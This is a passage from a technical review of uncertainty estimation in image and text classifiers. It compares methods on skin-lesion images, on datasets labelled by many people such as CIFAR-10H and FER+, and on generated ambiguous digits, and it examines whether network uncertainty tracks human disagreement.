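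- DropConnect works like Monte Carlo dropout but switches off random connections between units rather than the units themselves.
- Flipout is a Bayesian network that draws new weights on every pass, varying the draw from image to image.
- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) makes a single pass and scores an image by its distance from a learned centre for each class.

On the two-class head, every method had an accuracy between 90.9% and 92.7% except Flipout, which reached 86.8% after unstable training. On five classes, Flipout scored 76.3% and the others scored between 87.6% and 90.2%.

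The comparison uses predictive entropy, which puts DUQ at a disadvantage. To compute an entropy, Koole and colleagues rescaled DUQ's closeness scores to add up to one. A lesion with scores of 0.9 for both classes is close to both centres, and one with scores of 0.01 for both is far from everything in the training data, but rescaling turns both pairs of scores into (0.5, 0.5). Koole and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the distance information that might have identified the second lesion as unfamiliar.

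The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty varied widely between methods. On the two-class head, mutual information made up 39% of predictive entropy for Monte Carlo dropout, 16% for Deep Ensembles, 3% for DropConnect and almost none for Flipout. The test images and network design were the same for all four, so these figures reflect the method at least as much as the lesions. Koole and colleagues report only total entropy for the indeterminate set, so it is unknown whether the members disagreed more on those lesions or were each less sure.

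### Higher entropy on the indeterminate lesions

Average predictive entropy was higher on the indeterminate lesions for every method and both heads.

| Method | Two classes: test → indeterminate | Increase | Relative increase | Five classes: test → indeterminate | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensembles | 0.160 → 0.392 | 0.232 | 146% | 0.236 → 0.651 | 0.415 | 176% |
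| DUQ | 0.134 → 0.337 | 0.203 | 152% | 0.204 → 0.497 | 0.293 | 144% |
| Flipout | 0.255 → 0.420 | 0.165 | 64% | 0.457 → 0.838 | 0.381 | 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.071 → 0.233 | 0.162 | 228% | 0.096 → 0.388 | 0.292 | 304% |
| DropConnect | 0.039 → 0.144 | 0.105 | 269% | 0.050 → 0.202 | 0.152 | 306% |

(For Monte Carlo dropout on five classes, Koole and colleagues print a relative increase of 253%, but their own averages give 304%.)

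They take a larger relative increase to mean that a method responds more to difficulty. By that measure, DropConnect does best on the two-class head, followed by Monte Carlo dropout, DUQ, Deep Ensembles and Flipout. Ranking by absolute increase reverses the order of the first four and puts Flipout third overall.

Overconfidence alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose a two-class network's raw score for its preferred class exceeds the other score by 4 on a clear lesion and by 1 on a doubtful one. Entropy is then 0.090 nats on the clear lesion and 0.582 on the doubtful one, an increase of 0.49 nats, or about 550%. Doubling every raw score leaves the network's predictions and its ranking of the two lesions unchanged, but the score differences become 8 and 2, and the entropies fall to 0.003 and 0.365 nats. The absolute increase falls to 0.36 nats, while the relative increase rises to about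 12,000%.

Something similar probably happened here. On the two-class head, DropConnect and Monte Carlo dropout had the largest calibration errors, 0.057 and 0.043, against 0.013 for Deep Ensembles. Koole and colleagues call DropConnect the most overconfident method. DropConnect's average entropy on the indeterminate lesions was lower than that of Deep Ensembles on the ordinary test set, so a hospital could not use one entropy threshold for both methods.

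An AUROC between the two sets would show which method separates them best, because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Doubling the raw scores in the example would not change it. Koole and colleagues do not report an AUROC. The averages show that all five methods respond to these lesions, but they do not support a ranking of the methods.

The indeterminate lesions are not recorded as either "malignant" or "non-malignant", so no one can measure the networks' accuracy on them or, therefore, check whether the higher entropy was too high, too low or about right.

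### Lesions that the other networks get wrong

The ordinary test images do have labels, so Koole and colleagues could also grade their difficulty by counting misclassifications. When they evaluate a method, they assign each image a tier from 0 to 4, equal to the number of the other four methods that misclassify it. For example, an image that only Deep Ensembles, DUQ and Flipout misclassify is in tier 2 when they evaluate Deep Ensembles, but in tier 3 when they evaluate DropConnect.

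Leaving a method out helps only if the others make different mistakes. If all five networks were identical, the other four would fail exactly when the fifth did, and the tiers would only separate the fifth network's errors from its correct predictions. The networks do differ, but their uncertainty is similar. Koole and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the images in the same order of entropy and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On the two-class head, it ranged from 0.54 between DropConnect and Flipout to 0.91 between DUQ and Deep Ensembles. On five classes, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

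Koole and colleagues conclude from these correlations that difficulty is largely a property of the sample rather than the method. The agreement is useful in practice, because one pass of DUQ gives nearly the same ranking as five networks. But networks with the same design and training data can also learn the same misleading cue. Koole and colleagues noticed that almost all the non-malignant lesions with very low entropy had a measurement marker beside them, placed by a clinician. The networks seem to have learned that a marker means a harmless lesion. Every method would then rank marked lesions as easy, although a marker shows that a clinician thought the lesion worth measuring. Koole and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with other network designs. This would test part of their conclusion, but designs trained on the same images could still learn the same cue.

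For every method, average entropy rose with each tier up to tier 3, then fell in tier 4, which holds the images that all four other methods got wrong. Overconfidence was highest there, and the networks tended to be confidently wrong. Koole and colleagues call these images systematically misleading rather than ambiguous.

The way the tiers are built makes this dip less surprising. If a lesion were so ambiguous that each network's answer was an independent coin toss, all four other networks would be wrong only one time in 16. In 14 cases out of 16, between one and three would be wrong, which would put the lesion in tiers 1 to 3. The middle tiers therefore tend to collect images near the boundary between the classes, where entropy is high, while the top tier collects images that lead the networks to the same wrong answer, so a higher tier does not necessarily mean a more ambiguous image. Related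 networks make the same errors more often than independent ones, so some ambiguous lesions will reach tier 4 too, but the tendency remains.

Mislabelled images also end up in the top tier. If a benign lesion is labelled "malignant", good networks will confidently call it benign and all count as wrong. Koole and colleagues did not check how many of their tier 4 images were mislabelled. Cino and colleagues provide some reassurance. They studied a similar selection, the 823 images in the ISIC 2019 collection that all five of their network designs misclassified. They could trace the source of the label for 254 images, and pathologists had confirmed 245 of those labels.

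### Differences between hospitals

Pooling images from 18 sources makes the data realistic, but a lesion's entropy may then depend on where its image came from. Koole and colleagues regressed entropy on the information recorded for 3,617 images, including diagnosis, the patient's age and sex, body site and institution. For each variable they report partial η², the share it explains of the variation in entropy that the other variables leave unexplained.

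The strongest predictor of entropy was how the diagnosis had been confirmed. ISIC's categories include histopathology, a single clinician's assessment, and repeated imaging that showed no change. On the two-class head, partial η² for this variable was 0.285 for Flipout, 0.152 for Deep Ensembles, and 0.026 for both DropConnect and Monte Carlo dropout. Biopsied lesions had higher entropy, and 56% of them were malignant. Clinicians order a biopsy when a lesion looks suspicious, so this is indirect evidence that entropy follows a human judgement made without the network. Many benign test lesions never looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, so a stricter comparison would use only biopsied lesions, to show whether the indeterminate lesions have high entropy even relative to those.

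The institution had a smaller effect, with a partial η² between 0.01 and 0.03 for most methods. But for DropConnect on the two-class head, the institution's partial η² was 0.025, almost equal to that of confirmation type. All the variables together explained 45% of the variation in entropy for Flipout, 29% for Deep Ensembles and 8% for DropConnect, so most differences between images have causes that were not recorded.

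Images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital had the highest average entropy and lowest accuracy of any source, for every method. Their background is white, while images from the other sources have a black one. When Koole and colleagues replaced the white with black in 16 of these images, two-class entropy fell for all five methods, by 77% for DropConnect (from 0.283 to 0.064) and 15% for Deep Ensembles (from 0.504 to 0.430). Five-class entropy fell for four methods and rose slightly for Deep Ensembles. The edit also changed the contrast around the lesion, so the background may not be the whole explanation.

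These 16 images are the study's closest equivalent to a shifted set. Before the edit, their average two-class entropy was higher than that of the indeterminate lesions for every method except Monte Carlo dropout, where the two were nearly equal. With five classes, the indeterminate lesions had the higher average for every method except DropConnect. Sixteen images are too few to establish whether an unusual background or an ambiguous lesion raises entropy more, and the hospital's lesions may also have been harder to diagnose. But the unusual background apparently raised entropy enough to be a concern, even though the test set counts as in-distribution.

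The mix of diagnoses can mislead in a similar way. Entropy was lower on darker skin, but the test set contains almost no malignant lesions on dark skin, and benign lesions have low entropy on any skin tone. Koole and colleagues warn against reading the lower entropy as a sign that the networks work equally well on darker skin.

### Sending the most uncertain lesions to a doctor

A hospital might use a network to classify the clear cases and refer the uncertain ones to a dermatologist. With Deep Ensembles on the two-class head, the error rate was 7.4% on all lesions and 2.5% after the most uncertain 20% were set aside. In 1,000 lesions, the network would make 74 errors, 20 of them among the 800 lesions it keeps and 54 among the 200 referred. Referral would therefore remove about 73% of the network's errors. Referring 200 lesions at random would remove only about 15 errors.

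A plain softmax network provides most of this benefit without a special uncertainty method. Its AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions was 0.881, compared with 0.889 for Deep Ensembles and slightly lower values for Monte Carlo dropout and DUQ. Deep Ensembles also had the lowest AURC on this head, 0.012 against 0.016 for plain softmax, partly because they were more accurate. On the five-class head, DropConnect and Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest AURC, 0.020. Flipout was worst on both heads.

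The 20 errors left among the retained lesions should concern a hospital most, because no doctor would look at them. Koole and colleagues point out that a referral rule based on entropy does not refer the misleading cases on which the networks fail most consistently. Changing the threshold would not solve this, because some of these images have lower entropy than many that the network gets right.

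Referral also reduces the total number of errors only if the doctor is more accurate than the network on the referred lesions. Deep Ensembles were right on 146 of the 200, so a doctor would need to be right on more than 73% of them. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Van Nguyen (2019) estimated the combined accuracy of a network and a dermatologist by assuming that the dermatologist is right 60% to 80% of the time. If a doctor reviewed these 200 lesions with 80% accuracy, the total would fall from 74 errors to 60, while with 60% accuracy it would rise to 100. These accuracies come from a different diagnostic task, so the numbers are only illustrative. Referred lesions are also likely to be harder than average for doctors, in which case using a doctor's average accuracy overstates the benefit of referral.

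### Whether dermatologists find the same lesions hard

No clinician reviewed the lesions that Koole and colleagues' networks found uncertain. Other studies have compared networks with dermatologists, with mixed results.

Cino and colleagues asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of the images that all their networks had misclassified and 80 that all had classified correctly. The dermatologists were right on 29.6% of the misclassified images and 66.2% of the others. Agreement between their diagnoses and the recorded labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.08 on the misclassified images and 0.61 on the others. Image quality explains part of this difference, because the dermatologists had trouble with 18 images that were blurred or otherwise poor, and poor images were more common among the misclassified ones.

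The comparison uses the two extremes, so the gap would be smaller against ordinary images. It still supports the view that networks' shared failures often reflect something about the image. Some of these images seem to mislead people as well. The dermatologists' majority identified none of the 14 basal cell carcinomas in the misclassified group, calling six actinic keratosis and five squamous cell carcinoma. The six dermatologists also agreed with each other somewhat more than with the labels, with a corresponding kappa of 0.275, though the two statistics are not strictly comparable. Cino and colleagues did not measure the networks' uncertainty, so their results do not show whether the networks were confident in these errors.

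In *Dermatologist versus artificial intelligence confidence in dermoscopy diagnosis* (2023), 29 dermatologists diagnosed lesions and rated their confidence. The dermatologists and a network were more accurate when they were more certain, but the network's uncertainty showed almost no correlation with the dermatologists' confidence (R = −0.06, p = 0.77). Those two figures imply that only about 25 lesions were compared, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

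*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result in a much larger sample. It tested an ensemble of 90 networks on 1,571 lesions that doctors at seven German hospitals suspected were melanoma. The doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 5 while examining the patient, and the researchers also sorted the algorithm's confidence into five levels. Pathologists then established the diagnosis. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas detected and the share of other lesions correctly ruled out. Guessing would score 0.5.

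| Confidence level | Doctors, by their own confidence | Algorithm, by doctors' confidence | Doctors, by algorithm's confidence | Algorithm, by its own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The doctors' confidence and the algorithm's confidence were only weakly correlated, and lesions that doctors were unsure about were only slightly harder for the algorithm. But the doctors were much less accurate on lesions where the algorithm's confidence was low (0.62) than where it was high (0.93). The algorithm's uncertainty therefore followed a kind of difficulty that also affected the doctors, although they often did not notice it. So a test that defines hard lesions by doctors' stated doubt could find that a network's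 uncertainty rises little on them, even if that uncertainty predicts doctors' mistakes quite well.

The algorithm also performed worse at one hospital, where its AUROC for detecting melanoma was 0.775, against 0.921 at the others combined. The doctors' balanced accuracy there was close to their overall figure. Heinlein and colleagues suggest that larger and less pigmented lesions, older patients and lighter skin may explain the algorithm's poor result. They do not report its confidence by hospital, so it is unclear whether lower confidence would have signalled the problem.

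### Diagnoses missing from the training data

Koole and colleagues did not test a dedicated out-of-distribution set, and they say their results may not carry over to lesions unlike the training data. In an earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2020), Combalia, Hueto and colleagues looked at both difficult lesions and unseen diagnoses. They passed each image through a network 100 times, varying the passes with dropout, random changes to the image such as rotation and colour, or both. They then calculated the entropy and variance of the outputs, and a measure of how far the distributions for different classes overlap.

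Combalia and colleagues ran two experiments with these scores. The first tested whether uncertainty was related to classification errors on images from the 2018 and 2019 ISIC challenges, and the second tested whether it could detect diagnoses absent from training. For 2018, they created unseen diagnoses by moving some classes out of the training set. The 2019 test set already had an "unknown" category. They concluded that uncertainty predicts both errors and unseen diagnoses, but that a threshold for detecting unseen diagnoses is hard to choose without examples of them.

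Here "difficult" means misclassified, and the experiments do not directly compare hard lesions of known diagnoses with lesions of unseen diagnoses. Whether a lesion counts as hard or unfamiliar also depends on which diagnoses the researchers chose as classes. Actinic keratosis was one of the eight known diagnoses in the 2019 challenge, so an unusual example would have been a hard in-distribution image for Combalia and colleagues' network, whereas any actinic keratosis was an unseen diagnosis for Koole and colleagues' networks.

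## Images and sentences that people label differently

When many people label the same input, their disagreement gives a finer scale of difficulty than a flag such as "indeterminate", which only divides inputs into two groups. Researchers also don't need a separate hard set, because they can grade an ordinary test set from the same source as the training data. The network will normally have trained on similar hard inputs, whereas the radio galaxy and skin lesion researchers mostly left hard inputs out of training.

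### About 50 judgements for each image

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, deer, ship and truck. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected new labels for the 10,000 test images and named the result CIFAR-10H. They chose these images partly because people disagree more about low-resolution images.

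The researchers recruited 2,571 people online. Each person sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels, with an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check. They excluded 14 people who failed too many checks. The others gave 511,400 judgements, between 47 and 63 per image. A session took 15 minutes on average, or less than five seconds per image.

Human entropy is the entropy of the shares of votes each label receives. If 40 of 50 people choose "cat", 8 "dog" and 2 "deer", the shares are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.60 nats. Some researchers divide by the maximum, 2.303 for ten classes, which gives 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 49 people choose "cat" and one chooses "dog", the entropy is only 0.10 nats. Most CIFAR-10 images are closer to this second case. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the images account for most of the human uncertainty.

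### How closely networks follow human disagreement

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared human entropy with the predictive entropy of eight networks. On CIFAR-10H, Spearman's rank correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 across the networks. It ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+, a set of small grey photographs of faces, each sorted by up to ten people into one of eight emotions. Averaging the entropy of all eight networks raised the correlations slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57. Softmax confidence tracked human entropy about as well as predictive entropy did. Singh and Pakrashi cite a 2025 study by Mendes, Romano and Garlan that also found weak correlations, using one network for each of three image datasets.

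Singh and Pakrashi put more emphasis on the 50.4% of CIFAR-10H images for which all eight networks predicted the same class although people had not been unanimous. They call this a critical failure, but one mistaken click among 51 is enough to break unanimity. Suppose every image were clear and each person clicked the wrong label 2% of the time. The chance of 51 matching answers would be 0.98⁵¹, or 36%, so 64% of images would have at least one dissenting vote, the same share Singh and Pakrashi observed. Some CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous, so mistaken clicks can't explain all the dissent, but a count that treats a vote of 50 to 1 the same as 26 to 25 is a poor measure of ambiguity.

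When the networks agreed, they were also nearly always correct. Of the 5,044 images in this group, most of the networks misclassified only 8. On FER+, most of the networks misclassified 103 of the 1,195 images in the corresponding group, so confident agreement is a more serious concern there.

In *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Hagos and Lundström (2025) tested conformal set size, the measure Walls and colleagues used for radio galaxies. They trained networks of eight designs on four datasets and built the sets with three algorithms. LAC applies a probability threshold to each class, as in the radio galaxy study. APS adds classes in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold, and RAPS does the same with a penalty for large sets. They then correlated set size with the number of different labels people had given each image. The table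 shows the lowest and highest correlation among the eight networks.

| Dataset | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| FER+ | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| ImageNet-ReaL (everyday photographs) | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| MLRSNet (aerial and satellite images) | −0.01 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

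Hagos and Lundström rightly conclude that set size should not be taken uncritically as a measure of ambiguity, but some of these coefficients would be low even for a perfect network. With LAC, for example, ResNet18's sets on CIFAR-10H contained 1.04 classes on average, so at most about 4% of them had more than one. Even if those were exactly the images with the most human labels, the rank correlation would be only about 0.35, compared with the actual value of 0.13.

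The MLRSNet result probably has little to do with ambiguity. One image in the dataset is labelled aeroplane, airport, buildings, cars, pavement and trees, all of which can be correct at once. The number of labels reflects how much is in the picture, so there is no reason to expect a network's uncertainty to follow it.

Set size also depends on the network's probabilities. On FER+, the correlation between set size and softmax entropy was between 0.79 and 0.94. If the network's probabilities do not reflect human disagreement, converting them into sets will not add that information.

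More elaborate uncertainty methods do not solve the problem. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 18 methods on ImageNet-ReaL, for which several people had relabelled photographs from the large ImageNet collection. Almost all had a rank correlation with human entropy between 0.37 and 0.46, including a plain softmax network. Mucsányi and colleagues note that the maximum is below 1 because many images tie, but leave it open how far below. If a share t of the images tie at zero human entropy and there are no other ties, the maximum is

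√(1 − t³)

Hagos and Lundström found that about 84% of the images have only one label. These ties limit the correlation to a maximum of 0.63, so the observed correlations are stronger than they look. On CIFAR-10H, about 36% of images tie at zero and the maximum is 0.98, so ties do not explain the weak correlations there.

The exception was a score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. It was the best of the 18 at separating artificially corrupted photographs from ordinary ones, but it had almost no correlation with human disagreement, so it followed one kind of unfamiliarity and not difficulty. However, the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared with stronger ones.

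Splitting predictive entropy into average entropy and mutual information did not produce a similar separation. The two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the split. Mucsányi and colleagues consider some of this correlation unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet's training data and so less familiar to the network. Difficulty and unfamiliarity therefore partly overlap even in an ordinary test set.

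### Why a good network can have a low correlation

Human entropy is only an estimate. If 10% of all people would call a certain cat a dog, five annotators will still all choose "cat" 59% of the time, and ten annotators 35% of the time. With 50 annotators this almost never happens, but noise still affects the ranking of CIFAR-10H images. Annotators are nearly unanimous on most of them, so one or two stray clicks largely determine their order by entropy, and a rank correlation gives that order as much weight as the order of the disputed images.

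Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, also worried about noise in the human labels, so they added a test that needs no annotators. They cropped images by varying amounts and checked whether uncertainty rose as the images lost information. Cropping gives a known order of difficulty, but only for difficulty caused by missing information.

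Adding more annotators would not correct a habit they share, such as the astronomers' preference for FRII when unsure. Habits can also create disagreement that has little to do with the image, as when two groups use the word "contempt" differently for faces.

People and networks may also find different images hard. People's second choices in CIFAR-10H were mostly similar animals, such as dog for cat or horse for deer, but the networks often told these animals apart unanimously. The networks also disagreed on 255 images that people labeled unanimously.

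Training on a single label per image may be the most important cause, and Singh and Pakrashi emphasise it. Suppose 80% of people would call a certain kind of image a cat and 20% would call it a dog. If each training label comes from one person picked at random, the usual loss is lowest when the network outputs (0.8, 0.2), which has an entropy of 0.50 nats. If each label is the majority vote of many people, nearly all of these images are labelled "cat", and the loss is lowest close to (1, 0), where the entropy is near zero. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) warns that, for the same reason, conformal prediction with majority labels can severely underestimate uncertainty.

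Singh and Pakrashi link the higher correlations on FER+ to its majority-vote training labels. This part of their account is doubtful, because majority voting removes most of the information about disagreement. A simpler explanation is that the faces in FER+ are more ambiguous than the images in CIFAR-10H. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human entropy was 0.247 on FER+ and 0.075 on CIFAR-10H, so real differences between images are less likely to be lost in noise on FER+.

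Peterson and colleagues tested directly whether richer labels help. They took networks that had trained on the 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 training images and trained them further on 9,000 test images, using several kinds of label. They then compared the networks' probabilities with the human votes on the remaining 1,000 images, repeating this until every image had been held out once. Their measure was the cross-entropy:

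−Σ p_human(c) ln p_model(c)

The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are identical. It then equals the entropy of the human labels, which averages about 0.17 nats on CIFAR-10H. The table gives results for two of the eight network designs.

| Labels in the further training | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Recorded class | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Blends of two images and their recorded classes | 0.47 | 0.36 |
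| Average human votes for the whole class | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Human votes for the individual image | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| One human vote, drawn anew each time | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Networks trained on the votes for individual images matched people much more closely than networks trained on the recorded classes, so the poor fit was not due to the network designs alone. Training on one randomly drawn vote per image in each pass worked equally well, as the 80/20 example would suggest, though over many passes the draws gave the network many different votes for each image.

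Much of the improvement came without information about individual images. Training on votes averaged over each class, which show that people confuse cats with dogs but not which cats are confusing, gave more than half of the improvement over training on the recorded classes. Blending images, which uses no human votes, did better than class averages for DenseNet. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence heavily, so anything that lowers confidence can improve it. Peterson and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two entropies, which would show more directly whether training on human votes makes a network uncertain about the same images as people.

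### Sentences, reviews and exam questions

In natural language inference, a classifier labels a pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. People often disagree about the label. For example, some would say that "A man is walking his dog in the snow" implies "The man is cold", and others would say it doesn't.

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) used CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, a collection of such sentence pairs with many human labels each. Its method outputs a set of probability distributions that is meant to contain the distribution of human votes at a chosen rate. The sets achieved this rate on ChaosNLI, but the guarantee is an average over all sentence pairs, so equally large sets for every pair could also satisfy it, regardless of which pairs people dispute. Correlating set size with the entropy of the human votes would test more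 directly whether the method's uncertainty follows human disagreement.

Averaging the votes can also hide patterns of disagreement between annotators. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, keeps the annotators separate and uses conformal scores to compare a model with each of them. A model that seems overconfident when compared with the pooled votes may simply match the labels of one group of annotators.

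Language models can be extremely confident on subjective tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) tested how the language model Qwen3-14B predicts review scores without examples. The model assigned a probability close to 1 to one score and close to 0 to the others, although readers could reasonably disagree about whether a review deserves four stars or five. Small differences in confidence between reviews might still rank them sensibly.

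For multiple-choice exam questions, the natural measure of human difficulty is the share of candidates who answer wrongly, but that share can be high even when a question is unambiguous. For example, 80% of candidates may get the wrong answer to a question about an obscure treaty that has one clear answer, and a language model that has learned the answer should be confident. In such cases, a weak correlation between the model's confidence and the candidates' success rate would not be a flaw. It would be more informative to measure the model's accuracy at each level of human difficulty and check whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

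### Difficulty scores computed by networks

Few datasets have 50 labels per input, so researchers have also tried to compute difficulty from networks. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur proposed one such score, prediction depth, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. After each layer of a network, they find the 30 training images whose internal representations are most similar to the input's and take a majority vote of their labels. Prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer. For example, if the final answer is "dog" and the votes, counting the input as layer 0, are bird, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, the depth is 3.

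Prediction depth is fairly consistent between similar network designs and between training runs. When the researchers trained 25 networks on the same data, the other 24 agreed less on images that had a greater depth in one network. Predictions at greater depth were also less accurate on average. But prediction depth does not identify some hard images, which have a low depth even though most networks give them the same wrong answer, much like the lesions that misled all of Koole and colleagues' other methods.

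Baldock and colleagues show that images with a high depth tend to look confusing or mislabelled, but they do not compare depth with labels from many annotators. Depth also depends on an image's neighbours in the training data. An unusual image with no close neighbours could have inconsistent neighbour votes and a high depth even if a person would recognise it at once, so depth may reflect unfamiliarity as well as difficulty.

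Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, use a relative Mahalanobis distance instead. They pass each image x through a separate network, usually CLIP, which had trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers G(x), called features. The score for an image with label y is

RMD(x, y) = M_y(x) − M_all(x)

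M_y(x) = (G(x) − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (G(x) − μ_y)

M_all(x) = (G(x) − μ_all)ᵀ Σ_all⁻¹ (G(x) − μ_all)

Here μ_y is the average of the features for class y, and Σ is their covariance within classes, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The other two symbols are the average and covariance for all classes together. A low score means an easy image. (Cui and colleagues print a minus sign in front of both distances, which would reverse this, but their text and results treat low scores as easy.)

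To see the effect of the subtraction, suppose there are two features, and only the first separates cats from dogs. Cats are centred at (2, 0) and dogs at (−2, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. An equal mix of the two has a variance of 5 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

| Image labelled "cat" | Features | M_y | M_all | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
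| Halfway between cat and dog | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clear cat in a strange setting | (2, 5) | 25 | 25.8 | −0.8 |
| Typical dog with the wrong label | (−2, 0) | 16 | 0.8 | 15.2 |

Ordinary Mahalanobis distance, M_y, ranks the cat in a strange setting as the hardest image. The relative distance ranks it as easy as the typical cat, because its strangeness is unrelated to the choice between the classes. The relative distance therefore separates difficulty from unfamiliarity better, at least when the features are as neat as they are here. But it also gives the highest score to the mislabelled dog, which is not ambiguous.

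Cui and colleagues report that the score agrees broadly with human perception, but their evidence is selected example images, not a correlation with human labels. They also show that the score rises when they corrupt images or assign wrong labels. When they ranked ImageNet validation images by the score, a separate classifier misclassified close to 90% of the 500 highest-scoring images. This figure partly reflects labelling errors, because mislabelled images also get high scores.

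They then used the score to discourage overconfidence on hard training images. Their loss is

−ln p(y) − α s(x, y) H(p)

where H(p) is the classifier's predictive entropy, s is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with difficulty, and α sets the overall strength. A confident prediction has little entropy to subtract, so it costs more on a hard image than on an easy one.

On ImageNet, this reduced the expected calibration error from 5.3% to 1.6%, compared with 3.7% for a penalty equal for all images. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.1%. But the AUROC of predictive entropy for separating wrong predictions from right ones rose only from 0.850 to 0.852. The penalty mainly brought confidence closer to the correct overall level and did little to improve how predictions were ranked by uncertainty. Cui and colleagues did not test whether entropy followed human disagreement more closely.

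*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) divides hard examples into mislabelled, out-of-distribution and atypical ones. It adds known examples of each kind to ordinary datasets to test which hardness scores detect them. Several of these scores track the probability P that a classifier gives the recorded label during training. One of them, Data-IQ, averages P(1 − P) over training as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The average is 0.25 if P stays at 0.5, but only 0.0475 if P stays at 0.95 or 0.05. Data-IQ classifies an example as ambiguous if P stays at 0.5, easy if it stays at 0.95 and hard if it stays at 0.05, so its hard examples have low uncertainty by definition.

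In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) measure unfamiliarity by formability, which is how much the probability of a label rises when the model trains on the test input with that label. Suppose two equally plausible versions of a model give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If the label is then observed, the first version becomes nine times as plausible as the second, and the average rises to 0.82. If both versions had given the label a probability of 0.5, the average would not change. Both cases start with a predictive entropy of 0.693 nats, but formability is 0.32 in the first and zero in the second. An image that people dispute but the model has seen often should therefore have high entropy and low formability. In the paper's experiments, formability matched the best existing measures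 of epistemic uncertainty in many settings.

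## Handwritten digits generated to be ambiguous

Researchers who generate images can choose how ambiguous to make them, instead of estimating the ambiguity afterwards as they must with galaxies, lesions and photographs. They can also produce thousands of images and put similar ones in the training data, so that the test images are hard but not unfamiliar. They usually generate handwritten digits, which are simple and let anyone check the result.

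Weiss and colleagues define an input as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a true probability above zero. Taken literally, this includes even a 7 that one reader in a thousand would call a 1, so they aim for digits for which two classes are about equally likely.

### Making an image between two digits

Their generator, AmbiGuess, uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image to a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Here there are only two numbers, so each image becomes a point on a map. Digits between 3 and 8 take five steps:

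1. Train an autoencoder on 3s and 8s only. On a map of all ten digits, the path between two of them may cross a third, as when 4s lie between the 0s and the 7s.
2. Choose a separate region of the map for each digit. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's points from points drawn at random from these regions, while the encoder learns to fool it. The 3s and 8s end up in their own regions, with a nearly empty gap between them.
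3. Pick a point in the gap and decode it into an image, favouring places where a small step changes the image a lot.
4. Label the image. The discriminator gives the point a score for each digit, and dividing by the sum turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 0.45 for 3 and 0.30 for 8 become 0.6 and 0.4.
5. Discard the image if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.25, or by more than 0.4 for training images.

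Weiss and colleagues made 20,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits in this way, and as many from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. They did not use the classifier under test to make the images, so the images do not favour any particular uncertainty score. But the discriminator labels the images without human input, and because the gap is nearly empty by design, it has hardly any examples there from which to learn how likely each reading is. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that most people would see a plain 0 in one digit it labelled as ambiguous between 0 and 1, although they found few such failures among 300 digits.

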